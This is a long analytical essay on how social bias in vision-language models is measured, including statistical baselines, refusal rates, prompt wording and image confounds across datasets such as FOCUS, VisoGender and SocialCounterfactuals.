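Of the four models compared, GPT-5 had the largest gender gap in the multiple-choice salary task. But in the biography task, only one of its 18 significance tests, which covered race, gender and their combination in six occupations, gave a p-value below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. Chen and colleagues point out that a few extreme salaries, or effects in opposite directions, could hide a real bias. Even so, the biography probably gave GPT-5 a better basis for a salary than the face did. Llama's recommendations in this task still differed significantly by race.

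A hiring manager would learn more from the task with the biography, since real candidates have CVs. The forced-choice task is more useful for finding associations that might appear when a model has less information.

### When the picture already suggests an answer

Every FOCUS image shows someone at work, so a model can use the occupation to answer the multiple-choice question about salary. If the image shows a doctor, for example, the model can roughly estimate the salary from what doctors earn. When Chen and colleagues asked for a brief reason with each answer, 57% of the reasons for salaries and 65% of those for education referred to the context. The context very likely affects the answers, although a model's stated reasons aren't reliable evidence of how it reached them.

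All versions of a photograph show the same job, so the job alone can't create a difference between groups, but it can hide one. The highest bracket is "over $100,000", so a model that estimates $150,000 for a Black doctor and $200,000 for a White doctor would choose that bracket for both. The job can also change the direction of a bias. In the biography task, race gaps were largest for CEOs in some models and shrank or reversed in other occupations.

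Howard and colleagues had the same problem with SocialCounterfactuals. The toxicity of BakLLaVA's output varied much more between groups for pictures of boxers and special education teachers than for pictures of bankers and secretaries. An average over all occupations therefore depends on which occupations remained after filtering.

One solution is to remove pictures that show a job. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* used another model to find and exclude photographs with a recognisable occupation. The drawback is that the remaining photographs are balanced but not matched.

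### Leading questions

The wording of some prompts encourages stereotyped answers. Chen and colleagues begin the forced-choice prompts by asking the model to estimate how people in society judge others, "even if these judgments may reflect stereotypes or be socially undesirable". A model that follows this instruction may be reporting a prejudice that it would not apply in a hiring decision. This is another possible reason why GPT-5's results are so different in the salary task, where the prompt has no such instruction.

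In their question about friendliness, Howard and colleagues mention a new study showing that "you can predict how friendly someone is just by looking at them". A model that accepts this false premise is gullible, but not necessarily prejudiced. Groups can still be compared, because every picture gets the same prompt, but the results don't show how often the model would make such judgements if the prompt didn't encourage them.

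Adding one sentence to the prompt can change the result considerably. When Howard and colleagues told LLaVA-13b not to base its judgement on characteristics such as race, gender or body type, the 90th percentile of its MaxToxicity for characteristics fell from 0.39 to 0.18. The same instruction raised the score of LLaVA-Gemma, a smaller model, from 0.30 to 0.38.

To check the effect of their wording, Chen and colleagues described the two pictures as the same person, as two people edited from one photograph, or simply as two people. At most 2.7% of the choices changed. They didn't test the phrase about stereotypes, which is more important.

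Using many wordings of a question is safer than relying on one. *Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* uses 648 versions of the prompt for each of its three groups of concepts, so no single phrase could decide the result. But its method needs the probability that a model gives to each answer, which companies generally don't provide for most commercial models.

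### Refusals

A model can also refuse to answer. Chen and colleagues discarded 19.2% of the forced-choice comparisons, and 87% of those were refusals. In the other discarded comparisons, the model's choice changed with the order of the pictures. They discarded 9% of the comparisons about education, 13% of those about income, and 35% of those about safety.

The safety results are therefore less certain than the others. Suppose that 35% of the comparisons between women and men were missing, and that women won 60% of the rest. Women's true share of wins could be anywhere from 39%, if men would have won all the missing comparisons, to 74%, if women would have. The real uncertainty is probably much smaller, since Chen and colleagues kept the same share of comparisons for men and women. But the share they kept on the safety question differed by about 11 percentage points between races, which makes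 the safety results for race harder to trust.

Refusals can be biased too. GPT-4o refused to give keywords for 4.0% of obese men and 5.9% of obese women, compared with 0.6% to 1.5% for the other groups. Howard and colleagues think the refusals partly explain its low toxicity scores. The model may have avoided insulting obese people by declining to discuss them.

How a refusal affects the result depends on the scoring method. Fraser and Kiritchenko scored a high-status answer as 1, a low-status answer as −1 and a refusal as 0. One of their models, miniGPT-4, refused about 40% of the status questions, so its average had to fall between roughly −0.6 and 0.6, however biased its other answers were.

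Forcing a model to answer doesn't necessarily help measure bias. In the multiple-choice task, DeepSeek-VL2 often chose the same option for everyone, so its answers hardly differed between groups and provided almost no evidence about its biases.

Refusals have since become a much bigger problem. Hirota, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models*, took 300 prompts from each of four existing tests and checked the answers by hand:

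| Test | GPT-5 refusals | Claude 3.7 Sonnet refusals |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRS | 52% | 81% |
| ModScan | 49% | 98% |
| SB-Bench | 83% | 100% |
| The test with 81 concepts | 97% | 98% |

Open models refused often too. Even the lowest rate among the three that Hirota and colleagues checked, for Qwen2.5-VL-32B on PAIRS, was 35%.

Many of these refusals may be correct. Nobody can tell from a photograph whether someone is stubborn, and Fraser and Kiritchenko explicitly accept a refusal as unbiased. But if a model answers only 3% of the questions, the test can't show how it behaves when it does make a judgement. Adding more questions of the same kind would mostly produce more refusals.

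Hirota and colleagues' solution is to set tasks unrelated to the person in the picture. They attach a FairFace photograph as if it showed the user, then ask for a story about an imaginary person, an explanation of a term such as linear algebra, or the answer to an exam question. An unbiased model should do equally well for every demographic group and should not give the characters in its stories different jobs depending on the group pictured.

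None of the five models checked for refusals declined any of these tasks. All 20 models in the full comparison showed some difference between groups. For example, the stories for men featured more mechanics and those for women more nurses. On a scale from 0 to 100, the gender score for stories was about 15 for GPT-5 and between 21 and 48 for the open models. The scores for explanations and exam questions were mostly below 6. Chance probably accounts for part of these smaller scores, because the measure can't go below zero.

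These tasks also let researchers ask many questions about the same images, and they work with commercial models that refuse to judge people. But they measure how a model treats its users, so they can't show whether it would mistake a female doctor for a nurse.

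## How many images a bias score needs

A model with no bias will rarely score exactly zero on these tests, because the results of a small test almost never divide evenly between groups. Before treating a score as evidence of bias, a tester needs to know what score chance alone would produce. Some well-known published scores are about the same as the score chance would produce.

### The main measures

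In VisoGender, a model chooses between "his" and "her", and Hall and colleagues measure its bias with the *resolution gap*, which is its accuracy for men minus its accuracy for women. A model that picks the right pronoun for 90% of male doctors and 80% of female doctors has a gap of 0.10. A gap of zero means that the model is equally accurate for men and women, but its accuracy may still be low.

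The other measures are for image search, where the tester looks at the top K results. *Bias@K* counts each man as +1 and each woman as −1 and takes the average. *Skew@K* and *MaxSkew@K* are skew and MaxSkew calculated on the top K results. *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away* (2022) applied skew to vision-language models, after earlier work had used it on LinkedIn's searches for job candidates.

Suppose that the top five results for "the doctor and their patient" show four male doctors and one female doctor, from a collection with equal numbers of each:

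- Bias@5 = (4 − 1) / 5 = 0.6
- Skew@5 for men = ln(0.8 / 0.5) = 0.47
- Skew@5 for women = ln(0.2 / 0.5) = −0.92
- MaxSkew@5 = 0.47

Bias@K has a sign, so a preference for male engineers and a preference for female nurses cancel out in the average. MaxSkew can't fall below zero, so preferences in opposite directions add up instead, but differences due to chance add up too.

Cheng and colleagues adapted skew for chat models, which label pictures instead of ranking them:

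skew = ln(predicted share / true share)

The predicted share is a group's share of the pictures that the model labels with a concept, and the true share is the group's share of the pictures that really show the concept.

This version gives extreme values when a model rarely uses a label. Suppose a model labels only three people in a balanced test set "bad student", and two of them are Indian. With seven races, the skew for Indian people is ln((2/3) / (1/7)), or 1.54, which would suggest a severe bias but is based on only three pictures. Five of the races have no pictures with this label, so their predicted share is zero and their skew is minus infinity. The published formula has no rule for this case.

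A tester should therefore report how often the model used each label. If the pictures given a label were drawn at random from seven equal groups, the largest skew would average about 0.13 with 700 pictures and about 0.4 with 50.

Like the score of 1.6 for old people and "belligerent", other scores on CMSC seem impossibly high. With seven equally represented races, MaxSkew can't exceed ln 7, or 1.95. Cheng and colleagues report an average MaxSkew of 3.98 for LLaVA-7B on the education concepts, and averages above 2.2 on the other two kinds of concept. Base-2 logarithms would raise the limit only to 2.8. Elsewhere they give the same model a score of 1.48 on CMSC as a whole, which can't be the average of three higher numbers. The two tests might have used different lists of concepts in the prompt, which could explain this mismatch but not the 3.98.

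### What chance alone produces

VisoGender has 20 two-person images per occupation, and the worker is a man in half of them. If a model picks five of the 20 at random, it gets a 3–2 split 70% of the time, a 4–1 split 27% of the time and a 5–0 split 3% of the time. The MaxSkew scores for these splits are 0.18, 0.47 and 0.69, so the average score is 0.28. If it picks ten images instead, the average is 0.15.

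| | MaxSkew@5 | MaxSkew@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Lowest of six models | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Highest of six models | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Hall and colleagues checked this by assigning the gender labels at random 3,000 times, and got 0.277 and 0.150. They concluded that most models were more biased than random retrieval, "mostly at least 1 standard deviation away". That is weak evidence, because chance alone produces a score at least one standard deviation above the chance average about one time in six. None of the six models in their main comparison scores two or more standard deviations above chance on either measure. ALIGN, one of three extra models in the appendix, scores 2.7 standard deviations above chance at K = 10.

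Bias@K is better at detecting a consistent bias toward one gender, because chance differences cancel out over the 23 occupations. CLIP's mean Bias@5 was 0.11, with a standard deviation of 0.38 between occupations. The standard error is 0.38/√23, or 0.08, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.27 and includes zero. Its mean Bias@10 was 0.16, with a standard deviation of 0.22. The interval is then 0.07 to 0.25, so CLIP is probably biased toward pictures of men.

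The evidence is weaker for some of the other models, although Hall and colleagues say that all of them favor men. SLIP's Bias@10 was 0.00. Its Bias@5 went from 0.06 to −0.18 when they reversed the order of the two people in the caption, but neither Bias@5 figure is clearly different from zero.

The same problem affects the scores on SocialCounterfactuals. Howard and colleagues set K equal to the number of groups, so each group's fair share is one image and its skew is the logarithm of the number of its images that the model picks. If a model picks 12 images at random from 12 equal groups, the most frequent group has two images about 31% of the time, three images 52% of the time and four images 14% of the time. Random picking gives an average MaxSkew of 1.02, the same as CLIP's score.

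| Part of SocialCounterfactuals | Groups (and K) | Random choice | CLIP | FLAVA | ALIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and gender | 12 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.98 | 1.40 |
| Physical characteristics and gender | 10 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.28 |
| Physical characteristics and race | 30 | 1.1 to 1.2 | 1.19 | 1.12 | 1.55 |

The last row has a range because some cells contain only a few images, which limits how often one group can appear. Each model's score is an average over about 32 test occupations, so a score produced by chance for race and gender would usually fall within 0.09 of 1.02. ALIP's score is far outside this range, so its bias is real. The scores for CLIP and FLAVA are inside it, although Howard and colleagues say that all six models they tested show significant skewness.

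CLIP may still be biased, because random choice isn't quite the right comparison for matched images. A model unaffected by race and gender would still score some scenes higher than others. It would give all 12 versions of its highest-scoring scene nearly the same score, and if they filled the top 12 places, MaxSkew would be zero.

Something like this seems to happen. CLIP and FLAVA had several occupations with a MaxSkew of zero, which random choice from 12 groups would produce only about once in 19,000 occupations. An occupation with just one counterfactual set would automatically score zero, but SLIP would then score zero on it too, and SLIP had no occupations with a score of zero. CLIP also scored 0.77 after further training, well below the random average. A model could therefore score 1.02 and still have real preferences.

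A better baseline would be to shuffle the group labels within each counterfactual set and recalculate the score, perhaps 1,000 times. Each shuffle preserves the model's tendency to favor certain scenes but breaks any link with race or gender. If the real score is higher than nearly all the shuffled scores, chance is unlikely to explain it.

### Comparing scores between datasets

MaxSkew can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69, on a test with two equal groups, however biased the model is, but it can reach 2.48 with 12 groups. The score that random choice would produce also rises with the number of groups. Howard and colleagues report that CLIP's MaxSkew was 0.269 on VisoGender and 0.323 on PATA, and conclude that SocialCounterfactuals reveals much more skewness. But CLIP's scores on VisoGender and SocialCounterfactuals are both about what chance would give, so the difference between them isn't evidence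 that either dataset is better at finding bias.

Their small trial with three attributes has the same problem. CLIP's MaxSkew@60 was 0.693 when they crossed race, gender and physical characteristics, compared with 0.567 to 0.59 for pairs of attributes on the same images. They take this as a sign of greater bias, but choosing images at random would also give a higher score with more groups, from about 0.5 with 12 groups to about 1.3 with 60. The 0.693 is ln 2, the score when a group has two of the 60 images and its fair share is one.

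How much a score shows also depends on K. Seth and colleagues used K = 1,000 for FairFace and K = 100 for PATA, to retrieve a similar proportion of each dataset. *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023) also used 1,000 for FairFace. With 1,000 results and seven equal groups, random retrieval would score only about 0.1 on average, so a score of 0.3 would be good evidence of bias, whereas it would be almost no evidence at K = 5 with two groups.

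Even scores from a single paper may not be comparable. Seth and colleagues found that they had calculated skew with different settings for different models, and correcting this changed the starting scores.

Any measure based on the most extreme group has this weakness. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) studied six ways of summarizing how much a model's performance differs between groups, including the largest difference, the average deviation and the variance. All six were too high on average. In simulations with 5,000 people divided evenly into groups, the error grew with the number of groups, because each group became smaller.

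Suppose a tester has 600 images and a fair model that answers "yes" to half of them. If the images show two groups of 300, the gap between the groups will average about 3 percentage points by chance, but if they show 12 groups of 50, the gap between the highest and lowest groups will average about 23 points. A tester who compared the two figures might conclude that this fair model has a severe intersectional bias but hardly any gender bias.

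Lum and colleagues recommend using the variance, because it is easy to correct:

corrected variance = observed variance between groups − average sampling variance

In the example with 12 groups, each group's "yes" rate has a sampling variance of 0.25/50, or 0.005. The observed variance should also be about 0.005, which leaves a corrected variance of about zero.

The bootstrap, the usual way to calculate a confidence interval, makes the problem worse because resampling the data adds a second layer of noise. When Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with no real differences between them, the 95% bootstrap intervals for the uncorrected variance never included the true value of zero. Subtracting both layers of noise gave intervals that included zero more than 99% of the time.

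### The size of bias that a dataset can detect

Detecting a small bias requires a large dataset. In *Is Your Classifier Actually Biased?*, Ethayarajh (2020) considered a language model that is 5 percentage points more accurate on sentences that fit gender stereotypes than on sentences that don't. A tester would need 11,903 examples to claim bias with 95% confidence. WinoBias, then the largest dataset for this purpose, had 3,160 examples, enough to support that claim only if the gap was at least 9.75 points.

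These figures are deliberately cautious, because Ethayarajh used a bound that holds for any distribution and assumed the largest possible variance. The normal approximation gives about 1,540 examples for a measured gap of 5 points, or about 3,140 for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. With either method, halving the bias roughly quadruples the number of examples needed. *Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) uses this relationship to measure bias, treating a model as less biased if a test needs more examples to establish a difference.

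Hall and colleagues are much more optimistic about small datasets. They repeatedly kept a fifth of the images in VisoGender, measured CLIP's resolution gap each time, and found that it hardly varied. They concluded that a dataset that size would probably have given the same result.

The published figures can't be right for that experiment, though. With one single-person image per occupation and gender, there are 23 men and 23 women, so the gap can only change in steps of 1/23, or 0.043. The reported average of −0.139 lies between two of these steps, so the standard deviation must be at least 0.017, but the reported value is 0.010. The researchers may have dropped one image in five instead of keeping only one in five.

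By direct calculation, however, a fifth of the images would be too few to establish CLIP's bias. On the full set of single-person images, CLIP's gap of −0.14 has a margin of error of about 0.07, so the bias is clear. With a fifth of the images, the margin would be about 0.15, which is larger than the gap. Even the full dataset is too small for some of the other findings. BLIP-2's gap of 0.07 on two-person images has a margin of about 0.08, so it isn't clear that the model does better on men.

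### Why matched images need fewer examples

Counterfactual sets can detect smaller biases than the same number of unrelated photographs. Suppose that σ is the standard deviation of a model's answers within each group, and r is the correlation between its answers to two images in the same set. The variance of the difference within a pair is then

s² = 2σ²(1 − r)

With unrelated photographs, r is zero and the variance is 2σ². If r is 0.8, the variance is a fifth as large, so a tester needs a fifth as many images for the same precision.

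This works because the setting affects the model's answers for both the man and the woman. If a scene looks like a doctor's office and makes the model more likely to answer "doctor", that effect disappears when the tester subtracts one answer from the other.

Suppose a model sees 100 hospital scenes, each with a man in one version and a woman in the other. It gives the same answer to both versions in 84 scenes, calls only the man a doctor in 12, and calls only the woman a doctor in four. In total, it calls 60 men and 52 women doctors, a gap of 8 points. The standard error is 3.9 points, so the gap is just large enough to be statistically significant. If the same totals came from unrelated photographs of 100 men and 100 women, the standard error would be 7.0 points and the gap could easily be due to chance. The correlation between the answers to the two versions is about 0.69, and a tester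 would need roughly 320 unrelated photographs of each gender to match the precision of the 100 pairs.

The same mathematics applies when two models answer the same questions, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends paired comparisons. Its worked example gives a one-third reduction in variance for a correlation of 0.5, but the formula gives a reduction of half. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that pairing and averaging repeated answers together made it possible to detect differences several times smaller.

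Repeating a question removes only part of the noise, because the pictures stay the same. In another of Miller's examples, asking each question twice reduces the variance by a third and asking it four times reduces it by half, but no number of repeats reduces it by more than two thirds.

A tester also should not count every answer as separate evidence, because answers to several questions about one picture tend to be similar, as do answers about different edits of the same photograph. Miller found that allowing for such groups made the standard error three times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage. For image datasets, testers should treat each source photograph and its edits as one unit, as Chen and colleagues do when they resample FOCUS by source photograph.

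The table below shows the smallest bias that a tester would have an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level. This is estimated as 2.8 × s/√N, where N is the number of pairs and s is the standard deviation of the difference between the two answers in a pair. The estimates assume evenly split yes-or-no answers with a correlation of 0.5 between matched images, which makes s 0.5. VisoGender has no matched images, so its s is 0.71.

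| Comparison between two groups | Images per group | Smallest detectable bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| VisoGender, men and women, one occupation | 15 | 51 |
| VisoGender, men and women, all occupations | 345 | 11 |
| FOCUS, one occupation | 8 | 49 |
| FOCUS, all occupations | 48 | 20 |
| CMSC test images, two races of the same gender and age, one concept | 24 | 29 |
| SocialCounterfactuals, two race and gender groups, one occupation | 50 | 20 |
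| SocialCounterfactuals, two race and gender groups, all occupations | 7,936 | 1.6 |

These are rough figures, especially for the smallest samples, and a better match would improve them. But none of the datasets can reliably detect a bias of 10 points in a single cell. That would take about 200 matched pairs, and detecting a bias of 5 points would take about 785.

Checking every cell also creates false alarms. The 12 race and gender groups in SocialCounterfactuals form 66 pairs, so there are 10,428 comparisons across 158 occupations. At the 5% significance level, a fair model would appear biased in about 520 of them, so a tester who reports only the most striking results will make any model look biased.

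### More images or more concepts

More images per concept make the score for that concept more precise. They do little to show how biased the model is in general, because it may treat the next concept quite differently. Suppose that a tester measures bias on C concepts, with N pairs of images spread evenly among them. The variance of the average bias is

t²/C + s²/N

Here t is the standard deviation of the true bias between concepts, and s is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair, as before. Adding images reduces only the second term, while adding concepts reduces the first.

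The table compares the standard error of the average with that of the score for a single concept, using 12,000 pairs, t = 0.10 and s = 0.5.

| Concepts | Pairs per concept | Standard error of the average bias | Standard error for one concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0.100 | 0.005 |
| 18 | 667 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| 158 | 76 | 0.009 | 0.057 |

With one concept, almost all of the uncertainty about the average comes from not having tested other concepts. For example, the tester may know the bias for nurses to within about a percentage point but have little idea whether it is typical. With 18 concepts, doubling the number of images would reduce the standard error only from 0.0240 to 0.0238, while doubling the number of concepts without adding any images would reduce it to 0.017.

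The last column shows the drawback of a broad dataset. A tester who wants to know about one concept, perhaps because a company will use the model to recruit nurses, does better with a narrow dataset. Size and breadth therefore conflict much more when the aim is a precise score for every concept than when it is an overall average.

Evaluations of language models have a similar limit. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) studied tests in which one AI model judges the answers of others. With a single judge, reliability on a scale from 0 to 1 levelled off between 0.60 and 0.79 on four sets of questions as questions were added. On one set, a single judge needed 153 questions to be as reliable as two judges with 30. Judges in these tests correspond to concepts in a bias test.

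The average can also hide bias, because a preference for men in one occupation cancels out a preference for women in another. A tester should therefore also estimate t, using the same correction from Lum and colleagues. With 76 pairs per concept, sampling alone gives the scores a variance of about 0.0033. If their observed variance is 0.0133, the difference is 0.01, and t is its square root, 0.10.

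The formula assumes that the concepts are a random sample of all the concepts a tester cares about. Miller similarly treats test questions as a draw from an imaginary, much larger collection. The formula's assumption clearly fails for these datasets. The makers filtered the occupations in SocialCounterfactuals and VisoGender, which may have removed some of the strongest stereotypes. If so, the average will be too low, and adding more occupations chosen in the same way won't correct it.

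The concepts aren't independent either. In SocialCounterfactuals, near-duplicates such as "ceo" and "chief executive officer" make C effectively smaller than 158. All 158 are also occupations, which is a bigger problem because a model's bias on one job is probably a better guide to its bias on other jobs than to its bias on personality or education.

If half of the variance between concepts is variance between kinds of concept, the first term of the formula splits in two, and half of t² is divided by the number of kinds instead of the number of concepts. With 12,000 pairs, the standard error of the model's average bias across all kinds would be 0.071 for 158 occupations, which are all one kind, and 0.044 for CMSC's 18 concepts, which cover three kinds. The even split is only a guess, but it shows how 18 varied concepts could give a more precise estimate than 158 similar ones.

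## Whether only the demographic attribute changes

Adding images to a dataset reduces the margin of error but does not remove confounds. If the men in a dataset tend to appear in different surroundings from the women, a larger dataset gives a more precise estimate of the combined effect of gender and surroundings, rather than the effect of gender alone.

Suppose a model doesn't use gender. It labels 70% of people as doctors when medical equipment is visible and 40% when it isn't. If equipment appears in 60% of the men's pictures but only 40% of the women's, the model will label 58% of the men and 52% of the women as doctors. With 100 pictures of each gender, the 95% confidence interval for this 6-point gap runs from about −8 to 20, so a careful tester would draw no conclusion. With 10,000 of each, it runs from 4.6 to 7.4, and the tester would report a gender bias that doesn't exist.

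### Clues to gender in real photographs

Real photographs contain many features that could have this effect. *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (Meister, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) found cues to gender throughout COCO and OpenImages, including a picture's average colour and people's poses and positions. It concluded that removing these cues is largely infeasible, partly because a model may need some of them to recognise objects.

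In the 2025 conference paper *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues examined whether such cues distort bias scores. They used four sets of real photographs with gender labels, each with equal numbers of men and women. First, they trained classifiers to guess gender from a single feature of each photograph. For colour, they shrank the photograph to 8 × 8 pixels. For background, they blacked out the person. For objects, they gave the classifier only a list of the objects a detector had found. Random guessing would be right half the time.

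| Benchmark | Colour | Lighting | Objects | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-gender | 56% | 51% | 76% | 61% |
| FACET | 57% | 50% | 71% | 62% |
| MIAP | 58% | 52% | 73% | 58% |
| PHASE | 68% | 60% | 81% | 66% |

Objects revealed the most about the demographic attribute. This result needs some care because the paper's examples include a skirt, which is arguably part of a person's gender presentation rather than a confound.

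Next, the team altered the photographs and measured how much the bias scores changed. They shifted the colours, changed the brightness, blacked out 10% to 30% of the objects, or blurred the background. They tested six chat models with questions such as "Is this person selfish?" and subtracted the share of "yes" answers for women from the share for men. For five CLIP-type models, they calculated MaxSkew on the top 1,000 search results.

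Small alterations often had large effects. Blacking out a tenth of the objects changed the score of LLaVA-OneVision, a chat model, by an average of 20%, and the score of one version of CLIP by 17%. The weakest background blur changed two chat models' scores on COCO-gender by 166% and 175%, and CLIP-type models' scores by up to 43%. Changing the brightness had much less effect, shifting every chat model's score by less than 10%. The alterations also changed how the models ranked. On FACET, blacking out objects moved Qwen2-VL from the least biased chat model to the second most biased.

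The percentages can make small changes look large. For example, a gap that goes from 0.6 percentage points to 1.65, or to −0.45, has changed by 175%. Hirota and colleagues excluded only gaps below 0.5 points, so a gap of 0.6 points would still count.

They conclude that current tests capture responses to irrelevant features "rather than actual gender bias". I think the experiment supports a weaker conclusion, because blurring can change a score even when the background isn't a confound. Suppose that equal numbers of men and women stand in front of blackboards, and a model predicts that all of them could become teachers. Once the blackboards are blurred, the model may rely on gender stereotypes instead, producing a gap that wasn't there before. The paper's mathematical argument rules this out by assuming that an alteration preserves the mix of backgrounds, but blurring every background changes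 the mix.

There is some direct evidence that confounds matter. Features that predicted gender better also tended to change the scores more, with a correlation of 0.31 for chat models and 0.54 for CLIP-type models. So predictability accounts for roughly 10% and 29% of the variation in the size of the changes, leaving most of it unexplained.

Hirota and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test without confounds. Nobody can label and balance every background and colour, removing every cue would also remove useful information, and generated images bring biases of their own. They recommend publishing each bias score together with its average change under alterations like these, and suggest one way to combine the two:

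combined score = bias × (1 + α × change)

The tester chooses α, which sets how much stability counts. In one example, a model with a gap of 0.05 that changes by 10% is preferred to one with a gap of 0.03 that changes by 50%. This isn't very persuasive, because even a 50% increase would raise the smaller gap only to 0.045, and the larger gap would need a 10% decrease to get that low. The formula also gives this ranking only if α is above 2. But reporting the change is a good idea, especially when two models have similar scores.

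### Flaws that cancel out and flaws that don't

Counterfactual sets deal with the background by giving every group the same one. A simplified formula shows which problems this solves:

output = effect of the scene + effect of the group + effect of any flaw in the picture

When a tester compares two groups within a set, the effect of the shared scene cancels out, and so does the effect of any flaw that appears in both groups' pictures. A flaw that appears in only one group's picture still affects the comparison, and the tester will mistake its effect for bias.

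Howard and colleagues looked through the images in SocialCounterfactuals and found flaws of both kinds:

| Occupation | What many of the pictures show | Same for all groups? |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmer, software developer | People with glasses | Yes |
| Umpire, security guard, opera singer | People who look overweight | Yes |
| Farmer | Darker skin than usual for each race | Yes |
| Football player | American football or soccer, depending on race | No |
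| Barber, hairdresser | A client of the race that the caption gives to the worker | No |
| Priest | Poor depictions of Middle Eastern and Latino women | No |

A shared flaw mostly limits what a result applies to. A score for programmers, for example, applies only to programmers with glasses, which is a minor limitation. A flaw is more serious when it affects the attribute the tester wants to compare. If nearly every umpire looks overweight, the "skinny" and "obese" umpires may look too similar for a model to treat them differently. The farmers' darker skin could hide a racial bias in the same way.

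A flaw that differs within a set can produce a bias score even when the model has no racial preference, as the images of football players show. The image generator drew American football for White, Black and Latino players, and soccer for Indian, Asian and Middle Eastern players. Howard and colleagues suspect that it picked up what "football" means in different countries. Suppose that a model has no racial preference but associates the words "football player" more strongly with American football than with soccer. Its top 12 results would all come from six of the 12 race and gender groups, so MaxSkew would be at least ln 2, or 0.69, even if the model treated those six groups equally. Generating more images of football players would reproduce the same pattern. The CLIP filters probably couldn't catch the problem, since both sports match the caption, and "football player" is among the 158 occupations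 in the final dataset.

Barbers may be another example. In the part of the dataset that crosses race with physical characteristics, two of the six models Howard and colleagues tested, LaCLIP and OpenCLIP, had their highest skew for barbers. A picture of a "Black barber" in which only the client is Black can't show whether the models are biased about barbers, though they may be.

In the hand-checked sample, the generator drew men in 12% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern women and 2% of those meant to show Asian women. It drew women in 0% of the images meant to show Middle Eastern men and 1% of those meant to show Asian men. If a model always scored men 10 points above women, these errors would reduce the measured gap to 8.8 points for Middle Eastern people and 9.7 for Asian people. A tester could wrongly conclude that the model was less biased against Middle Eastern women than against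 Asian women.

The filter that checks whether CLIP recognises each person's gender should remove most of these sets, but Howard and colleagues ran their main comparison of six models before applying it. When they repeated the comparison with the filter applied, the results were largely similar, so the missing women probably had little effect on the overall scores.

The generator drew midwives and maids only as women, so losing these occupations was better than keeping them. A test of gender bias is meaningless if the images of "male" midwives show women. The generator had no trouble drawing women as policemen or handymen, so not every strong stereotype caused this problem.

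### Filtering with the model under test

Howard and colleagues used CLIP to help choose the images in SocialCounterfactuals, then used those images to test CLIP. This could make CLIP look less biased than it is. The first filter discarded a whole set if any image scored too low against its caption. If CLIP tends to give women low scores for "plumber", the sets in which women score much lower than men are the most likely to be discarded, and those sets would have shown the most bias. Other models benefit less from this filtering, if at all.

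The results are consistent with this but don't prove it. In the race and gender part, CLIP's average Bias@K was −0.12, meaning about 44% of the people it retrieved were men. OpenCLIP and LaCLIP, which are closely related to CLIP but trained differently, scored 0.50 and 0.47, or about 75% men. However, FLAVA scored −0.02 despite having no role in the filtering, so a model can score near zero without having chosen the images. A fairly simple check would be to filter the original candidates with OpenCLIP instead and see whether OpenCLIP then looked less biased than CLIP.

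Howard and colleagues acknowledge that the filters may introduce bias from CLIP. They respond that filtering made the images more accurate and that nobody could check millions of images by hand. They add that training on the dataset reduced skew in other models, such as FLAVA, so any bias from the filters must be smaller than this benefit.

These are good reasons to filter, but they don't resolve the concern about measurement, because a dataset can be useful for training FLAVA and still produce too low a score for CLIP. The similar results before and after the gender and race check are more relevant, but they aren't conclusive because both versions had already been through the much stricter first filter.

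### Editing only the face

Chen and colleagues prioritized control over size when they made FOCUS. Its 480 images come from 48 real photographs and cover one kind of social concept, occupation (CEOs, doctors, cooks, nurses, teachers and lawyers). Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image edited the faces to show two genders and five races (White, Black, Asian, Latino and Middle Eastern).

The editor received the same instructions each time except for the target group. It had to preserve the background, clothes, body, pose, lighting, expression and approximate age. It could change hair and accessories if the new face would otherwise look wrong.

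Chen and colleagues checked the edits more thoroughly than was done for most larger datasets. They first measured how much the pictures changed and found an average difference of 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. The edits are therefore concentrated on the face, but the rest of the picture also changes. If these are averages per pixel and the face fills less than about 13% of the picture, most of the total change is outside the face, though much of that may be harmless noise from redrawing the image.

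They also used GPT-4o to identify the race and gender of people in a subset of the images. Its answers matched the intended labels 97.9% of the time, and all the mismatches were about race. This suggests that the images show the intended attributes consistently, but one AI model was used to check another's images, and both models may reflect the same narrow stereotype of what a Latino person looks like.

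Expressions were harder to keep constant. In 12.1% of the images, the expression differed from the most common one among the versions of the same photograph. These differences could easily affect answers to a question about whom a model would feel comfortable approaching. When Chen and colleagues removed those images, the groups' results on that question hardly changed (their correlation with the original results was 0.94).

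Another possible problem is that a woman's face on a man's body may look odd. To test this, the researchers separated images in which the edited gender matched the original photograph from those in which it didn't. The gender gap in salary answers was 0.112 in the matching images and 0.148 in the others, so it didn't depend entirely on the mismatch. But this check brings back the confound that FOCUS was designed to remove, because the men and women in the matching images come from different photographs, with different clothes and surroundings. Only the full dataset keeps these details the same, since it includes every photograph with both genders.

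To test whether a different image editor would change the results, Chen and colleagues remade 120 images with OpenAI's GPT-5 Image, using two photographs per occupation, and repeated the multiple-choice questions with three models. They describe the overall patterns as similar. However, in three of the six combinations of model and question, the gender gap had the same direction with both editors for only half of the occupations, as would be expected by chance. With so few photographs, the gaps are too uncertain to show whether the editor caused the differences.

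Even a trivial change to an image can alter an answer. When the team flipped the images horizontally, about 18% of the salary answers and 9% of the education answers changed, but the differences between groups didn't change significantly.

To calculate uncertainty, they resampled the source photographs, keeping the edits of each one together. In the forced-choice task, the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in 11 of 12 combinations of model and question for the gender effect and in 10 of 12 for the race effect. In the multiple-choice task, the interval for the average gap excluded zero in only 1 of 8 cases for gender and 4 of 8 for race.

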